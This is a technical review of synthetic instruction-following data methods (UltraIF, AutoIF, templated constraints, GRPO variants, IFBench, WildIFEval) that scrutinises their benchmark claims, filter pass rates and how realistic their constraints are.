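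The paper's claim to outperform all previous methods also needs some qualification. After SFT, UltraIF scores below Evol-Instruct and Conifer on LiveBench and below AutoIF on FollowBench. Preference training puts it ahead everywhere except FollowBench, but that stage uses 8,000 more examples, and the baselines apparently had no preference training. An and colleagues also report that UltraIF beats "state-of-the-art methods" by 1.5 points on InFoBench, 4.6 on LiveBench and 2.62 on FollowBench, but these are exactly the differences between their own larger run before and after preference training.

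UltraIF also concludes that the smaller supervisor gives better results, but this is only partly right. With the 8B supervisor, the SFT model scored higher on LiveBench (46.6 against 42.2) and on all three turns of Multi-IF, but about four points lower on both InFoBench and FollowBench. No model was trained on unmodified prompts with responses from the 8B supervisor, so the effect of the added constraints in that setup is unknown.

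### Catching up with Meta's own model

UltraIF claims in its abstract that a Llama base model caught up with Meta's instruct version for the first time, and An and colleagues kept that claim when they published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. The claim comes from a larger run that used the 8B supervisor, about 175,000 SFT examples and 20,000 preference pairs. That run also added prompts from No Robots and OpenHermes and included multi-turn conversations.

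| Test | UltraIF, larger run | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 71.35 | 69.13 |
| IFEval, loose | 75.42 | 74.86 |
| Multi-IF, first turn | 69.63 | 68.54 |
| Multi-IF, second turn | 58.28 | 59.63 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 46.86 | 51.26 |
| InFoBench | 80.70 | 81.33 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 56.0 | 57.1 |
| FollowBench | 62.55 | 63.41 |
| HumanEval (code) | 55.49 | 65.24 |
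| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.00 | 80.80 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.44 | 68.54 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 31.4 | 18.3 |
| LiveBench, all | 23.1 | 25.9 |

"Close to" is a fair description of UltraIF's results on tests of instruction following. It is ahead on IFEval and the first turn of Multi-IF, and about a point behind on most of the others. The largest gap is on the third turn of a conversation. In code and mathematics it is ten to thirteen points behind, which isn't surprising for data that mostly teaches constraints. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares responses to 500 difficult user requests with GPT-4's, preference training almost doubled UltraIF's win rate, from 16.0% to 31.4%.

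Getting this close with about 200,000 examples is impressive, since An and colleagues cite reports that Meta used tens of millions. But the responses came from the instruct model that UltraIF was trying to match. Training a base model to imitate that model's best responses should bring the two closer, and those responses already reflect Meta's larger training effort. The abstract accurately describes "using only 8B model as response generator and evaluator", but the 70B model split the prompts and wrote the check questions used to train the composer.

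The result on IFEval also depends on who measured Meta's model. An and colleagues took its scores from the benchmarks' own publications rather than testing it. Peng and colleagues retested it and got higher scores. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open project that trains assistants from the same Llama base models, reports a still higher score, while Ren and colleagues report a slightly lower one. Meta's own figure is the average of four scores, a strict and a loose score for whole prompts and the same pair for single constraints.

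| Model and source of the scores | Strict | Loose | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in An and colleagues | 69.13 | 74.86 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in Ren and colleagues | – | 73.8 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in Peng and colleagues | 72.6 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in Lambert and colleagues | – | 80.6 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in Meta's paper | – | – | 80.4 |
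| UltraIF, larger run, in An and colleagues | 71.35 | 75.42 | 77.3 |

UltraIF leads Meta's model by 2.2 points on the strict score, or about 12 prompts, but measurements of Meta's model differ by more than that. Depending on the source, UltraIF is slightly ahead or several points behind. Running both models through the same evaluation would show which scores higher.

An and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own filtered responses. IFEval rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points, Multi-IF by 3.7 to 5.4, and LiveBench and FollowBench by a little over two each. This is better evidence for the method than the comparison with Meta's model, because the trained model outperforms the model that supervised it. A control trained on the model's own responses to unmodified prompts would make the evidence stronger.

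The smaller runs provide little evidence about general ability. With 10,000 examples, UltraIF after SFT was slightly behind AutoIF in mathematics and code and ahead in conversation. An and colleagues describe "significant improvements" over AutoIF in coding, but even after preference training UltraIF led by only 47.56 to 46.34, a difference of two problems out of 164.

### How much the constraints and the filter contribute

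An and colleagues also tested two parts of the pipeline separately. In one experiment, they varied how many times the composer worked on each prompt before SFT. Scores peaked at three rounds, but improved by only 0.73 to 1.66 points. When they instead left out the filter, scores fell by 3.35 to 5.36 points. The filter mattered more for harder prompts, presumably because the supervisor broke more of their constraints.

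The filter therefore seems to contribute more than the extra rounds of constraints, and it might account for most of UltraIF's 4.25-point advantage over unmodified prompts on loose IFEval. An and colleagues didn't run the experiment that could show this. They could have split the unmodified ShareGPT prompts, written check questions for the constraints already in them, and filtered those responses in the same way. Without that experiment, the comparison with unmodified prompts combines the effects of harder prompts and better responses.

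Hui and colleagues found a similar benefit from filtering. Their pipeline also keeps a response only if a model answers "yes" to every check question. With 10,000 examples, the filter raised average scores on IFEval from 72.1 to 75.8 and on FollowBench from 53.7 to 55.3. They warn that the filter may favor easy prompts.

Hui and colleagues also tested a step that UltraIF omits, in which a model checks each prompt for contradictions and rewrites the prompt if it finds any. Removing this step lowered the IFEval score by 4.5 points, slightly more than removing the filter did. Their constraints are drawn at random from a list, so their prompts probably contain more contradictions than UltraIF's, and UltraIF would gain less from the check. Still, the result makes it harder to assume, without testing, that UltraIF doesn't need it.

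An and colleagues report a third experiment, on adding conversations with several turns to the SFT data, but the numbers contain an error.

| | Multi-IF | InFoBench | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without multi-turn data | 40.12 | 77.78 | 46.60 |
| With multi-turn data | 43.13 | 79.86 | 54.20 |
| Gain, as printed | 3.01 | 1.18 | 5.10 |
| Gain, from the two rows above | 3.01 | 2.08 | 7.60 |

The two scores that don't fit, 79.86 and 54.20, are identical to those of a different, preference-trained model in the main results, so they are probably a copying error. If the printed gains are correct, the real scores are 78.96 and 51.70. Multi-turn data helps whichever scores are right, and An and colleagues included it in their larger run for this reason, but this makes it harder to isolate the composer's effect in that run.

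### Pass rates and cost

An and colleagues argue that UltraIF is much cheaper than AutoIF because it throws away less. They report how much of the generated data passed each method's filter:

| | SFT data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| AutoIF | 20% | 26% |
| UltraIF | 85% | 60% |

UltraIF concludes from this that its method cuts the cost of the same amount of data "by a factor of three to five". If cost depends only on how much data the pipeline has to generate, it falls by a factor of $85/20 = 4.25$ for SFT but only $60/26 \approx 2.3$ for preference training. Each preference pair needs both a passing and a failing response, which may be why UltraIF's rate is lower for preference training.

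The more basic problem is that AutoIF checks its constraints by running code, while UltraIF asks a language model. A method can have a high pass rate because its responses are good, its constraints are easy, or its judge is lenient. If the 85% refers to single responses to prompts with three questions each, the judge answered "yes" about 95% of the time ($0.85^{1/3} \approx 0.95$).

UltraIF's filter may be too lenient. Llama models of this generation were poor at finding broken constraints in Wen and colleagues' tests. In Peng and colleagues' test on hard constraints, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model of similar size and age to UltraIF's larger supervisor, picked the better response only 19.7% of the time. AutoIF's filter may reject some good responses, so its 20% doesn't measure quality either. Checking a few hundred accepted responses from each method by hand would show how many meet their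 constraints, but An and colleagues report no such check.

None of this makes UltraIF expensive, especially with the 8B supervisor. But we can't tell from the pass rates how much cheaper it is to get a *correct* example.

### What others got from the released data

An and colleagues published their training data on Hugging Face, where the SFT set named "175k" contains about 181,000 rows. Few later papers that mention UltraIF have trained on this data. Peng and colleagues copied UltraIF's scores from the original paper, and the IFDecorator team only tested a released model.

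Hui and colleagues did retrain on the full set, using only SFT. Their own method, DecIF, uses no real prompts. A model invents topics, tasks and situations, then writes prompts that combine these with constraints from a list of 30 types. They also tested the instruction-following part of Tülu 3's data. The table gives strict IFEval scores and the share of FollowBench constraints met for two base models.

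| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B: IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B: FollowBench | Qwen-3-8B: IFEval | Qwen-3-8B: FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, 10,000 | 39.00 | 57.97 | 49.91 | 67.35 |
| Evol-Instruct, 10,000 | 39.37 | 49.13 | 56.01 | 66.37 |
| Conifer, 13,000 | 44.36 | 59.98 | 57.49 | 73.13 |
| UltraIF, 181,000 | 64.14 | 67.20 | 68.02 | 73.76 |
| Tülu 3, 30,000 | 68.58 | 63.03 | 76.16 | 78.51 |
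| DecIF, 30,000 | 71.72 | 64.40 | 78.00 | 77.57 |

An and colleagues reported 69.87 on IFEval at the same stage, 5.7 points more than Hui and colleagues got. Some of the gap may come from the evaluation setup, since Hui and colleagues' scores for Evol-Instruct and Conifer are also two to three points lower than the UltraIF paper's. The result mostly holds up, but the claim to match Meta's model looks weaker.

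DecIF's lead on IFEval isn't very informative, because most of DecIF's constraint types come from IFEval. FollowBench is the fairer test, and on Llama the UltraIF data gave the best score of all. This is the strongest independent evidence that the method teaches something beyond constraints that a program can check. However, UltraIF's dataset is six times as large as DecIF's, and Hui and colleagues found that FollowBench scores kept rising as they added more of their own data, up to 90,000 examples. The advantage also disappeared on Qwen-3-8B, a newer base model, where training on UltraIF's 181,000 examples gave a score less than a point above training on Conifer's 13,000.

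### Newer training methods

UltraIF's training recipe has become outdated faster than its method for making prompts. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same 16,000 constrained prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 72.6 on IFEval before this training. It scored 75.6 with SFT, 66.9 with DPO, and 77.3 with reinforcement learning that used the share of constraints met as the reward.

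That doesn't show that UltraIF's DPO stage was a mistake, because the pairs were quite different. Zhang and colleagues always treated GPT-5's response as better than Qwen's, so the model could learn to copy GPT-5's style without learning to follow the constraints. UltraIF uses the answers to its check questions to pick the better and worse responses. Even in Zhang and colleagues' test, DPO did better than either alternative on FollowBench, and it raised a smaller Llama model's IFEval score.

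Their own method uses failed responses, which UltraIF's SFT stage discards. When a response breaks some of a prompt's constraints, they delete those constraints from the prompt and treat the response as a correct answer to what remains. A list of ten Chinese books in plain modern English fails the Shakespeare prompt, but it is a good response to "Recommend me ten Chinese books." Adding such examples to reinforcement learning raised Qwen's IFEval score to 81.0. The shortened prompts resemble UltraIF's simplified queries, except that the response determines which constraints to remove.

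Models trained from the same Llama base now score far higher than UltraIF did. Peng and colleagues started from Tülu 3's SFT model and used reinforcement learning to raise its strict IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5 and its FollowBench score from 62.0 to 68.6. *STAIF* (2026) starts from the same model and reports an average of 92.0 over the four IFEval scores, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 and nearly 15 points above UltraIF's best.

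## Appending templated constraints instead

The older alternative to UltraIF's composer is to append templated constraints. *Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoIF, which automates nearly all of this method, including writing the checking programs.

### AutoIF step by step

AutoIF's constraints are complete sentences with no slots to fill. But as with templates, AutoIF chooses each constraint regardless of the request it will be added to. A single large model, such as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, carries out most of the steps.

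1. People write 36 constraints with one requirement each. A few are ordinary, like answering in bullet points, but most are closer to word games: use only palindromes, avoid the letter E, answer in Morse code.
2. The model writes more constraints of this kind. Its instructions ask for constraints on format, not style, that a Python function can easily evaluate. They also give examples of what to avoid, and one of these is writing as a character from a Shakespearean play.
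3. For every constraint, the model writes several checking programs, each with three test cases. A test case is a sample response with a label that says whether it should pass.
4. The programs and test cases vote on each other. A program stays if it runs and gets more than half of the test cases right, and a test case stays if more than half of the programs agree with its label. A constraint needs at least one of each to survive.
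5. The model turns each program back into a sentence, and a small language model compares this with the original constraint. About 15% contradict it and drop out. (Dong and colleagues call this back-translation, but it has nothing to do with deriving constraints from a finished response.)
6. A script attaches each constraint to 16 random requests from ShareGPT, and the model writes eight responses to each combination. A response has to pass more than half of the constraint's programs.
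7. The model rates how well each response answers the request, from 0 to 10, and anything below 8 drops out.

AutoIF still needs an LLM judge for its last step because random pairing produces mismatches. Dong and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a news article paired with an instruction to answer in two words.

Many combinations fail this step. With Llama-3-70B, AutoIF turned 85,000 samples into 15,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 6,000 preference pairs, with a pass rate of 26%. The rate was 28% with Qwen2-72B and 34% with GPT-4. Dong and colleagues define the pass rate as the share of samples that score above 8 for answering the request. If An and colleagues used the same definition, the low pass rates they report for AutoIF are partly due to constraints that didn't suit the request, not only to the strictness of the code.

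Some very odd combinations survived anyway. To check for leaked test data, Dong and colleagues list the training prompts whose wording overlaps most with the benchmarks. These include a question about how to manage several subcontractors, to be answered using only words that name a body part; a request for the code of a simple Flappy Bird game, in words that have a homophone; and a request for a PowerShell script written as a series of book titles. Since these prompts weren't chosen for being odd, the dataset probably contains many more like them.

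The checking programs have faults too. One constraint asks for a five-line verse with a strict AABBA rhyme. The program that Dong and colleagues publish for it checks only the last character of each line. It requires the first three to match and the last two to match, which would be AAABB. The lines of their sample poem end in "bright", "might", "false", "horse" and "course", and it seems to pass because the first three words are followed by commas and the last two by full stops. Voting can't remove a mistake like this if most of the model's programs and test cases share it.

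The filters are still worth having, because they accounted for most of the improvement when Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on AutoIF data. With the filters, the model's loose IFEval score rose from 43.6 to 46.6 and its FollowBench score from 52.3 to 56.6. Without any of them, the scores rose only to 44.4 and 54.0.

Those figures include a training stage that is easy to run because programs check the responses. The model being trained writes several responses to each prompt, the programs score them, and DPO trains the model to prefer responses that pass most of the programs over those that pass none. Dong and colleagues call this online DPO because the pairs come from the current model. It scored 56.6 on FollowBench, compared with 54.0 for DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

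There is some evidence that training on templated constraints teaches a more general skill. Qwen2-7B also improved on InFoBench, from 79.3 to 82.8, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 11.9% to 18.6%. A larger model wrote its training responses, which could account for some of these gains. But Llama-3-70B-Instruct improved from 60.9 to 66.5 on FollowBench after training on its own responses, so a larger model's help can't explain that gain. Dong and colleagues didn't train a model on the same model's responses to the ShareGPT requests alone, so the effect of the added constraints is uncertain. The effect is similarly uncertain for UltraIF, whose data beat AutoIF's on most tests in An and colleagues' comparison.

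### Two constraints added to one question

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version of the method in *MDP-GRPO*. The paper is mainly about a training algorithm, and they built 3,000 constrained prompts to test it. A third of the seed prompts come from an earlier dataset and the rest are new, covering general questions, creative writing and help with materials.

The 26 constraint types fall into nine categories. Each type is a template with slots for things like forbidden words or numerical limits, and each has an exact check, such as a text-matching pattern. A script draws one to six constraints for a seed prompt, most often three to five. Compatibility rules stop it from combining contradictory constraints, such as two different rules about capital letters. The script then adds a sentence for each constraint to the end of the prompt and stores a formal version of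 each constraint for the checker.

Here is how this could work for "What is the meaning of life?", with two invented templates:

| Template | Filled in | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use the word "[word]". | Do not use the word "purpose". | Search the response for "purpose". |
| Answer in at most [N] words. | Answer in at most 40 words. | Count the words. |

The finished prompt is "What is the meaning of life? Do not use the word 'purpose'. Answer in at most 40 words." If the script had already drawn a constraint requiring the word "purpose", a compatibility rule would have blocked the constraint forbidding it.

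The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the share of constraints it meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{t=1}^{C} c_t(x,y)$$

Here $C$ is the number of constraints, and $c_t$ is 1 if the response meets constraint $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model writes four responses:

| Response | Avoids "purpose" | At most 40 words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words on love and friendship | Yes | Yes | 1 |
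| 30 words on finding a purpose | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| A 200-word essay on happiness | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| A 200-word essay on purpose | No | No | 0 |

The standard algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the others in the group. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the four values are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely.

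With so few possible rewards, ties are common. If all four responses meet both constraints, or none meets either, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues reduce ties by sampling the responses with different amounts of randomness. They add a second signal that compares each reward with a fixed midpoint of 0.5, and they penalize failures more heavily than they reward successes.

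The formula still has a more basic problem, because it has no term for answering the question. The one-word response "Banana" also avoids "purpose" and stays under 40 words, so it would get the full reward of 1. IFDecorator fills this gap with its intent check.

### Cheap rewards and adjustable difficulty

Templates are attractive mainly because the reward takes very little compute and is always the same for the same response. In RLCF, the judge's grading took far longer than the training, whereas a program can count words in a fraction of a second. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues trained each of their models on a single processor, though the models had only two or three billion parameters.

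They say they deliberately left out a judge for uses that need strict compliance, because judges can be biased or make things up. This argument is strongest for short checks that a person has written and tested, since a checker can also give consistent results that are wrong, as the rhyme checker in AutoIF does.

A developer can also set the difficulty directly by changing the number of constraints. In Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues' tests, the untrained model met every constraint in fewer than 10% of the prompts with four constraints. With five constraints, the model met them all in about 12% of prompts after training with ordinary GRPO, and in about 20% after training with their best variant. Running UltraIF's composer again gives less control over how much harder a prompt gets.

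### Templates in two recipes from 2026

Large developers still use the method. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an assistant from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters. One of the eight training stages is reinforcement learning on instruction following, and about half of that stage's data is 14,000 prompts whose responses a program can check.

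The process is similar to AutoIF's. People wrote a pool of single constraints, and Qwen3-235B expanded these into sets of two to six. One set requires exactly three paragraphs of under 40 words each, with the word "therefore" exactly once. Qwen also wrote a Python check for every constraint, and the team added the sets to existing user queries.

Two filters followed. The first removed prompts that were too easy, meaning the model in training passed more than 80% of eight attempts. The second removed prompts that Qwen itself couldn't satisfy in four attempts, which should catch most contradictions. It would also catch a faulty program that rejects every response, but not one that accepts bad responses.

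A response gets a reward only if it meets every constraint. Chang and colleagues also warn against rewarding anything optional. When they added about ten criteria per prompt for desirable but unnecessary content, the model began to write long, repetitive, catch-all responses.

The stage produced large gains:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench (new program-checked constraints) | 63.8 | 77.8 |
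| AdvancedIF (complex and multi-turn instructions) | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| Multi-challenge (multi-turn conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 87.6 | 86.4 |

The gains can't all be attributed to the templated prompts, because the same stage included 13,000 multi-turn conversations in which a model played a difficult user, and an LLM judge scored whatever the programs couldn't check. These conversations probably account for most of the gain on Multi-challenge. The templated prompts are the more likely cause of the gains on IFEval and IFBench, which test the same kind of constraint, but Chang and colleagues didn't train on the two datasets separately.

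Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a less clear case. Laguna's two coding agents get their constraints from the system message, where a developer might forbid certain tools or require an output format. Poolside found that without training on such constraints, more than half of tasks earned no reward because the model broke one of these rules before anyone evaluated its code.

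To make training data, Poolside had a model write behavioral requirements for each coding task, in the style of Evol-Instruct, and added them to the system message. Poolside also built a judge that splits a system message into separate requirements and scores the agent on each, much as UltraIF does with check questions.

Poolside then varied the number of requirements, the model that wrote the example solutions and the strictness of the filter. It also tested whether to keep the original system message, and dropped it. It tested whether generated rubrics were necessary, and "used simple requirement templates in the end". Together, the experiments improved both rule-following and the share of coding tasks solved, but Poolside gives no separate scores for rubrics and templates and doesn't explain its choice. Perhaps the templates did about as well and took less work, since a requirement with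 fixed wording hardly needs a separate rubric.

It isn't clear whether the templates replaced the generated requirements or only the criteria for judging them, so Laguna is weak evidence that templated constraints make better prompts. It does show that a developer in 2026 tried the more elaborate option and found it unnecessary.

### Constraints outside the list

A model trained on a fixed list of constraints may not learn to follow constraints outside that list. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* with IFBench, a set of 58 new constraints that programs can check. They found that most models "strongly overfit on a small set of verifiable constraints" from the existing benchmarks and did badly on the new ones.

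Chang and colleagues' results show how large the difference can be. They ran four open models of similar size through the same evaluation:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | 79.5 | 29.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 83.0 | 33.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 91.3 | 68.6 |
| Rufus-Air | 95.4 | 76.9 |

The lower scores may also reflect difficulty as well as overfitting, because many IFBench constraints are harder. Some require a keyword at an exact position in the text, or a response that repeats the part of the request between two character positions. But the official GLM-4.5-Air and Rufus-Air share a base model, and they are 12 points apart on IFEval and 43 points apart on IFBench. Better training can therefore overcome much of what makes IFBench hard, and most of that improvement doesn't show up in IFEval scores.

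Pyatkin and colleagues tried to remedy this with more variety, writing 29 further training constraints with checking programs. They found that reinforcement learning on program-checked rewards significantly improved precise instruction following, but IFBench remained difficult even for models trained specifically for this kind of task. Rufus-Air later did much better, although its training prompts also came from a hand-written pool. It had already reached 57.8 on IFBench after supervised fine-tuning on public datasets, before training on any of the 14,000 templated prompts.

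However, models are increasingly likely to have been trained on text similar to IFBench. Chang and colleagues removed 130 samples from those public datasets because their wording overlapped heavily with IFBench, compared with 21 for IFEval. Without this check, a model could score well partly because its training data included test material.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about generalization. Their training data covered only length, keywords, format, content and style, yet their model improved on most of the constraint types in IFEval, including some outside those groups. IFEval is an easier test than IFBench, though, because many of IFEval's constraint types closely resemble format or keyword constraints, and the model's earlier training may have included them.

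Moving from hard constraints to soft ones is more difficult. The table shows Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues' results as the percentage of prompts whose response met every constraint. "Own test" is a set of 500 prompts they made the same way as their training data.

| Model and training | IFEval | Own test | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 45.1 | 18.8 | 52.9 |
| With GRPO | 62.4 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
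| With MDP-GRPO | 64.1 | 32.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.8 | 20.8 | 59.8 |
| With GRPO | 58.5 | 24.8 | 58.9 |
| With MDP-GRPO | 59.8 | 25.2 | 59.1 |

Ordinary GRPO raised the IFEval scores by 17 and 12 points but left scores almost unchanged on FollowBench, which includes soft constraints. The improved algorithm raised Gemma's FollowBench score but not Llama's. The experiments used small models and only 3,000 prompts, so larger runs might transfer better, as AutoIF's did.

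Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that programs are a useful source of rewards, but that a model also needs rewards from a judge. When they repeated their training with only the programs, the score on CFBench, which has many constraints per prompt, fell from 72 to 59, and the IFEval score fell from 84.5 to 74.7. In two versions with only the judge, the CFBench score stayed between 70 and 73, while the IFEval score fell to 81.7 in one and 76.2 in the other.

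The list is also a limitation. In the conclusion of *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the IFBench team acknowledge that many constraints in real use have no easily verified answer, and that their own constraints may therefore seem "unnatural or contrived".

There is little evidence that training on contrived constraints makes ordinary responses worse, but that is mostly because few of these studies tested for it. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues found no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Rufus-Air's science and mathematics scores held up, but those tests have short correct answers and don't measure how well a model writes. AutoIF's higher win rate on Arena-Hard is more reassuring. But Rufus-Air scored only 38.6 in creative writing before its last training stage, against 60.3 for the official GLM-4.5-Air. Several training stages came before that measurement, so templated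 constraints may not have caused the gap.

### Templated constraints in natural sentences

Xu and colleagues combine the two approaches in ComplexIF. They take seed requests from three existing benchmarks and have a model remove every requirement about length, format, wording or tone, which leaves something close to a base query. The Shakespeare example would probably become "Recommend me some Chinese books", since the model keeps the subject. Xu and colleagues don't restore any of the original constraints. For the program-checked part of the benchmark, they draw one to three from IFBench instead.

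A second model plans the user's side of a conversation of four to ten turns. The plan may include only requests for content, so that it can't contradict a constraint on form. The first constraint goes into the opening message and any others go into later ones. A model then rewrites each of these messages so that the constraint reads like part of the request. The earlier example might become "What is the meaning of life? I'd like an answer in at most 40 words, without the word 'purpose'."

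The rewriting instructions require numbers to stay as digits, so "1" can't become "once", and they specify that "fluency does not override this". A program then compares the message with the original constraint, and Xu and colleagues discard the task if a number or quoted phrase has changed.

During the conversation, the user model adjusts each planned message to the assistant's last reply. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 then makes up to eight attempts at the final response, and the task stays only if at least one attempt meets every constraint. After some rebalancing, 1,245 tasks remained. They form a test set, but the same process could produce training prompts.

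The tasks are hard even though a strong model has solved each of them at least once. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, passed 48.4% of them, and the average was 25.1%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score today is probably higher. The average pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The length of the conversation made no measurable difference, and models followed early constraints as often as recent ones. Reasoning before answering helped, raising Qwen3.5-27B's pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%.

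The second part of ComplexIF has 1,471 tasks based on human-written criteria, such as keeping a persona or staying within a topic. An LLM judge checks most of these. Models met 90.6% of the individual criteria, but only 37.5% of the individual IFBench constraints. Lenient judging may explain some of this difference, since the choice of judge moved scores by several points. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that the criteria resemble what users routinely ask for, while the IFBench constraints require unusually precise control over the text. A request for a certain word at an exact position is still unusual, even when rewritten to sound polite.

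## Which method gives more realistic prompts

The ComplexIF tasks, which Xu and colleagues call realistic, are worded naturally but use IFBench constraints that few people would set. The topics are also less natural than they sound, since the sources include InFoBench and Multi-IF, whose prompts don't come from chat logs.

"Realistic" can mean at least five things, and each can be measured separately. The unrealistic requests in this table are invented:

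| Property | Question | Unrealistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Do users ask for this kind of thing? | Recommend me ten Chinese books without using a comma. |
| Number | Do users set this many conditions? | The same request with fifteen conditions |
| Combination | Do these types occur together? | Recommend me ten Chinese books in Shakespeare's tone, as JSON. |
| Fit | Does the constraint suit the task? | Recommend me ten Chinese books, using only words for parts of the body. |
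| Wording | Would a user put it like this? | Recommend books. The response must contain exactly 10 items. Each item must be Chinese. |

No one seems to have shown people a composer's prompts next to templated ones and asked which look real, so the evidence is indirect. It is much better for types than for the other four properties.

### Types of constraint

Templated constraints seem to differ most from real ones in their types. Ferraz and colleagues compared the 1,055 constraints in RealInstruct, which GPT-4 split from ShareGPT prompts, with the 25 types in IFEval. Only 6.3% of the real constraints matched any of these types, and 11 of the types never occurred. Only two constraints set how often a phrase should appear, and two banned certain words, though both kinds are standard in templated data. By contrast, 278 constraints, more than a quarter, required the model to include something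 specific, such as points about water safety or both sides of an argument.

Real constraints are also hard to categorize. Ferraz and colleagues created 21 categories for the constraints they had collected, but 304 constraints fit none of them. One required text that would pass AI detection tools, and another required a story divided into parts to maintain suspense.

The 6.3% overlap applies only to IFEval's list, which Zhou and colleagues chose so that programs could check it. A list with softer constraints would probably overlap more. The sample of 1,055 constraints could also miss rare types. A type that makes up one in a thousand constraints would be absent from a sample that size about a third of the time. But neither limitation matters much, because IFEval's types have been so influential. Goldstein and colleagues observe that the constraints in the dominant benchmarks are still mostly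 about words and formatting.

Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *WildIFEval*, collected a much larger set of real constraints from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They took the first message of each conversation and removed any that were non-English, about code or toxic. They then used Llama-3.1-405B to classify whether each remaining message had constraints, and kept the 10% with the highest-confidence "yes". GPT-4o split these messages into constraints, using a prompt adapted from Ferraz and colleagues. Finally, they thinned out 15 constraints that each appeared in more than 40 tasks and dropped tasks with more than eight constraints.

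The result is a benchmark of 7,523 tasks with 24,731 different constraints, and an average of 3.25 per task. (These figures don't quite fit together, since 7,523 tasks with 3.25 constraints each would have about 24,450 in total, but the difference is too small to matter.) Another model, DeepSeek-V3, sorted the constraints into eight categories:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
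| Include / Avoid | Things that must or must not appear | Mention the puppy's black spots. |
| Focus / Emphasis | What should get the most attention | Focus on the economic impact of the policy. |
| Style and Tone | Formality, voice and feeling | Keep the tone informal. |
| Persona and Role | A character or point of view | Act as a yoga coach. |
| Format and Structure | Layout and organization | Put the data in a table. |
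| Length | Limits on words, lines or characters | The poem should be 16 lines long. |
| Ensure Quality | Accuracy, coherence and clarity | Make sure the answer is not biased. |
| Editing | Changes to a text the user supplies | Do not paraphrase the text. |

The two content categories, Include / Avoid and Focus / Emphasis, were the most common, and Editing was the least common. The largest named category in RealInstruct was also about including something.

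But the categories are broad. "Include the word 'tournament' three times" and "mention the puppy's black spots" would both count as Include / Avoid, although only the first resembles a template. Some labels are also debatable. When a user asked the model to point out three specific mistakes in a student's yoga pose, DeepSeek-V3 labelled the constraint Editing. Lior and colleagues acknowledge that neither the splits nor the labels are always clear-cut.

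When the constraints were mapped by meaning, with similar ones close together, length, format and style constraints formed fairly distinct clusters, while content constraints were spread out. A fixed list could therefore cover much of what users want in length and format, but it would need an enormous number of entries to cover content. A composer has an advantage with content because it can write a constraint to fit each request.

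### Number of constraints

When people do set constraints, they seem to set three or four on average:

| Prompts | Where they come from | Constraints per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Templates | 1.4 |
| WildIFEval | Chat users | 3.25 |
| RealInstruct | Chat users | 3.5 |
| InFoBench | Experts and crowd workers | 4.5 |
| AgentIF | Developers of AI agents | 11.9 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because one splitter may count two constraints where another counts one. The figure for WildIFEval would also have been slightly higher if Lior and colleagues had kept tasks with more than eight constraints.

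These averages leave out the many prompts with no constraints. If 30% of requests have constraints, as Ferraz and colleagues estimated, and those have 3.5 each, the average over all requests is about one. UltraIF worked best when the composer added three constraints to every seed. A seed with none would end up with three, which is normal for a constrained prompt, but a seed that already had 3.5 would end up with 6.5. The average over all seeds would be about four. That is a little high, but templated data can be much further off in either direction because the developer chooses the number of constraints.

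Some real requests are much longer. One WildIFEval user wanted a study plan for four semesters and supplied sixteen courses, eight rules about prerequisites and a list of courses that run only in fall or spring. Lior and colleagues noticed that some of the most heavily constrained tasks were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into saying things it isn't supposed to say. A pipeline that selects complex real prompts could easily collect many of these.

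### Combinations and fit

Users don't combine constraints at random. Lior and colleagues measured this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two types occur in the same task with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

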